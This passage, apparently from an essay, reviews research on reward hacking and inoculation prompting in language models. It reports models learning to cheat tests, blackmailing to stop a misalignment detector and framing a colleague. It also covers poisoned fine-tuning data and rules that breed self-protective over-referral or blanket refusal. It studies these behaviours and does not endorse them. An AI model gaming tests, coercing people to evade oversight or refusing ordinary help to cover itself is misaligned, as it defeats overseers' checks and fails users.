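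Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The prompt described two ways to cheat. A program could exit before any test ran, or it could recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time.

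Jose and Stastny measured general misconduct by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an AI auditor that put the model through 101 invented scenarios. The other two came from longer tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the other, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading.

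Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes also did better. Once every answer in a group was a successful hack, the model had nothing more to learn, so misconduct levelled off too.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated reward hacking with bad character because of text it was trained on earlier. Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models have had mixed success, and some models have learned to cheat constantly while showing almost no other misconduct.

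### Changing the instructions instead of the reward

Trainers can stop rewarding hacks by closing the loopholes or penalising the model when it uses one. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the hacks also prevented the wider misconduct. But trainers can only close loopholes they know about, and penalties require a grader that can recognise the hack.

Anthropic also tried inoculation prompting, which leaves the reward unchanged but tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but the misconduct didn't spread to other behaviour. Jose and Stastny describe this as the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tested.

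The method also worked in their own experiment. With instructions such as "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models hacked as usual, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. The reward and the rewarded acts were the same as before, so the difference came from what the acts meant in context, since the trainer had now allowed hacking.

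Two teams had introduced the method in October 2025, both working with supervised fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

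Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves the training with less to change. The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this. If the model gives the next token of an example a probability of $p$, the push on that token's raw score is

$$1 - p$$

Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish 2% of the time. Training on an example in Spanish then pushes the model towards Spanish with a strength of 0.98, which is one minus that probability. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 90%, the strength is only 0.1, so training on the example does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

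The wording of the training instruction has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, which made them misbehave more widely. Telling the models during training that their code often contained subtle errors prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, as did telling them that they were malicious, evil assistants. A similar instruction that said only that they wrote code for users had no effect.

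Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on hacking itself. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on hacks, which were solutions that passed one visible test but failed others. Asking for such solutions in the training prompts made the model hack less and solve more problems correctly afterwards. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training.

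This is the reverse of what Azarbal and colleagues did, as a comparison of the two experiments shows.

| Training examples | Training prompt | Hacking afterwards, with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, written under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost | Instruction kept | Fell |
| The same honest answers | Instruction deleted | Rose for GPT-4o-mini |
| Hacks | Ordinary prompt | High |
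| Hacks | Request for a hack added | Lower |

In both experiments, the model seems to have learned whatever the prompt didn't account for. The table also gives context for a finding by Azarbal and colleagues, who report that training on honest answers with the instruction deleted produced nearly as much hacking as training on pure hacks. The hacks in that comparison still had the instruction attached, so the instruction was inoculating the model.

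### How well inoculation holds

Someone has to know about the bad behaviour in advance to describe it, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples in which it agreed with a user who was always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" kept the model from learning to agree with users who were wrong, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. The researchers suggest choosing the wording that best provokes the behaviour in the model before training. In the four cases where they could measure it, the correlation between how strongly a wording provoked the behaviour and how well it prevented the model from learning it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

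Inoculation also made two of the six tested models more willing to misbehave on request. Early results suggested that its protection weakens with longer training.

The evidence is more mixed for reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce the hacks itself and an instruction that permits them can make them appear sooner. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against hacking. Jose and Stastny cite a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute in which the method did not measurably reduce wider misconduct in the models tested. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports nevertheless describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and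 Claude Mythos Preview.

A model can also look safe because the test prompts don't resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary questions. It behaved well when someone bored on a road trip asked for ideas, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, compared with none when the question didn't mention that industry.

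So bad behaviour can spread beyond the exact task but stay within a category that the model itself has formed. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that, after inoculation, models that behaved well on standard tests misbehaved when the prompt looked like the inoculating instruction, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they usually do in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had similarly found that a misaligned model still misbehaved in some contexts after further safety training meant to correct it.

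When a trainer can find and close a loophole, doing so still seems better than inoculation, because it also makes the model solve the problem. Inoculation is more useful for loopholes that the trainer suspects but can't reliably detect.

### What a rule may teach about character

If a model can learn from a hack that it is the kind of system that cheats, it might also draw conclusions about itself from a rule. Anthropic makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its models and is used in training them. The example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Anthropic worries that if training enforces this rule even in the unusual cases where the advice isn't in the person's interest, the model will conclude that it is the kind of system that "cares more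 about covering myself" than about the person it is talking to, and will act that way in other situations.

Enforcing this rule amounts to a category-level signal, which can produce bad answers within the category, such as a pointless referral for someone who only wanted to talk about a bad day. Askell and colleagues suggest that it may also cause problems outside the category, which no test of emotional conversations would detect.

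The experiments on hacking and insecure code show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, and those on inoculation show that the apparent reason for an act affects how far the change spreads. The trained behaviour doesn't have to be harmful. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on popular tastes did not.

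But none of these experiments tested a well-meant rule that is merely too broad. A researcher could do so by rewarding one model for recommending professional help every time and another for recommending it only when it was useful, then comparing how self-protective they were on other subjects. In the goblin case, a habit of speech spread from one style to others, but that needn't involve any change of character. Askell and colleagues describe their view as Anthropic's current understanding and the broader trait as a risk.

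They also expect rules to generalise better when the model understands the reasons for them, so the constitution explains most of its rules. Jose and Stastny's results give reason for caution. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to approve of hacking and defended that view in debate. Yet after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more widely than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36.

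Training on documents did work when the model had no existing association with the behaviour. Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and a model trained on it reasoned more that way after it learned to hack. So explaining a rule may not be enough if the model already associates the behaviour with something else. Jose and Stastny used one model and far less text than a developer might, and they note that training on a constitution could be more effective.

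Askell and colleagues grant that firm rules are more predictable than good judgement, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to talk into behaving badly. They think rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate it. *Claude's new constitution* says Anthropic therefore keeps some "hard constraints" that Claude should never break.

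In the invented category of 100 requests, the model that could only partly tell harmful requests from harmless ones earned $81 - 2h$, where $h$ is the penalty for answering a harmful request, and refusing everything earned 0. Refusing everything therefore scores higher once $h$ passes 40.5, even though it turns away 90 people with harmless questions. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, $h$ would be far higher than that.

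The threshold is lower if people with bad intentions keep rewording their requests until one gets through. The model might then recognise only 5 of the 10 harmful requests instead of 8, and would earn $81 - 5h$, so the blanket refusal would be better once $h$ passed 16.2. Any bad habits the model learned elsewhere from the blanket refusal would make that rule a worse choice, but nobody has measured by how much.
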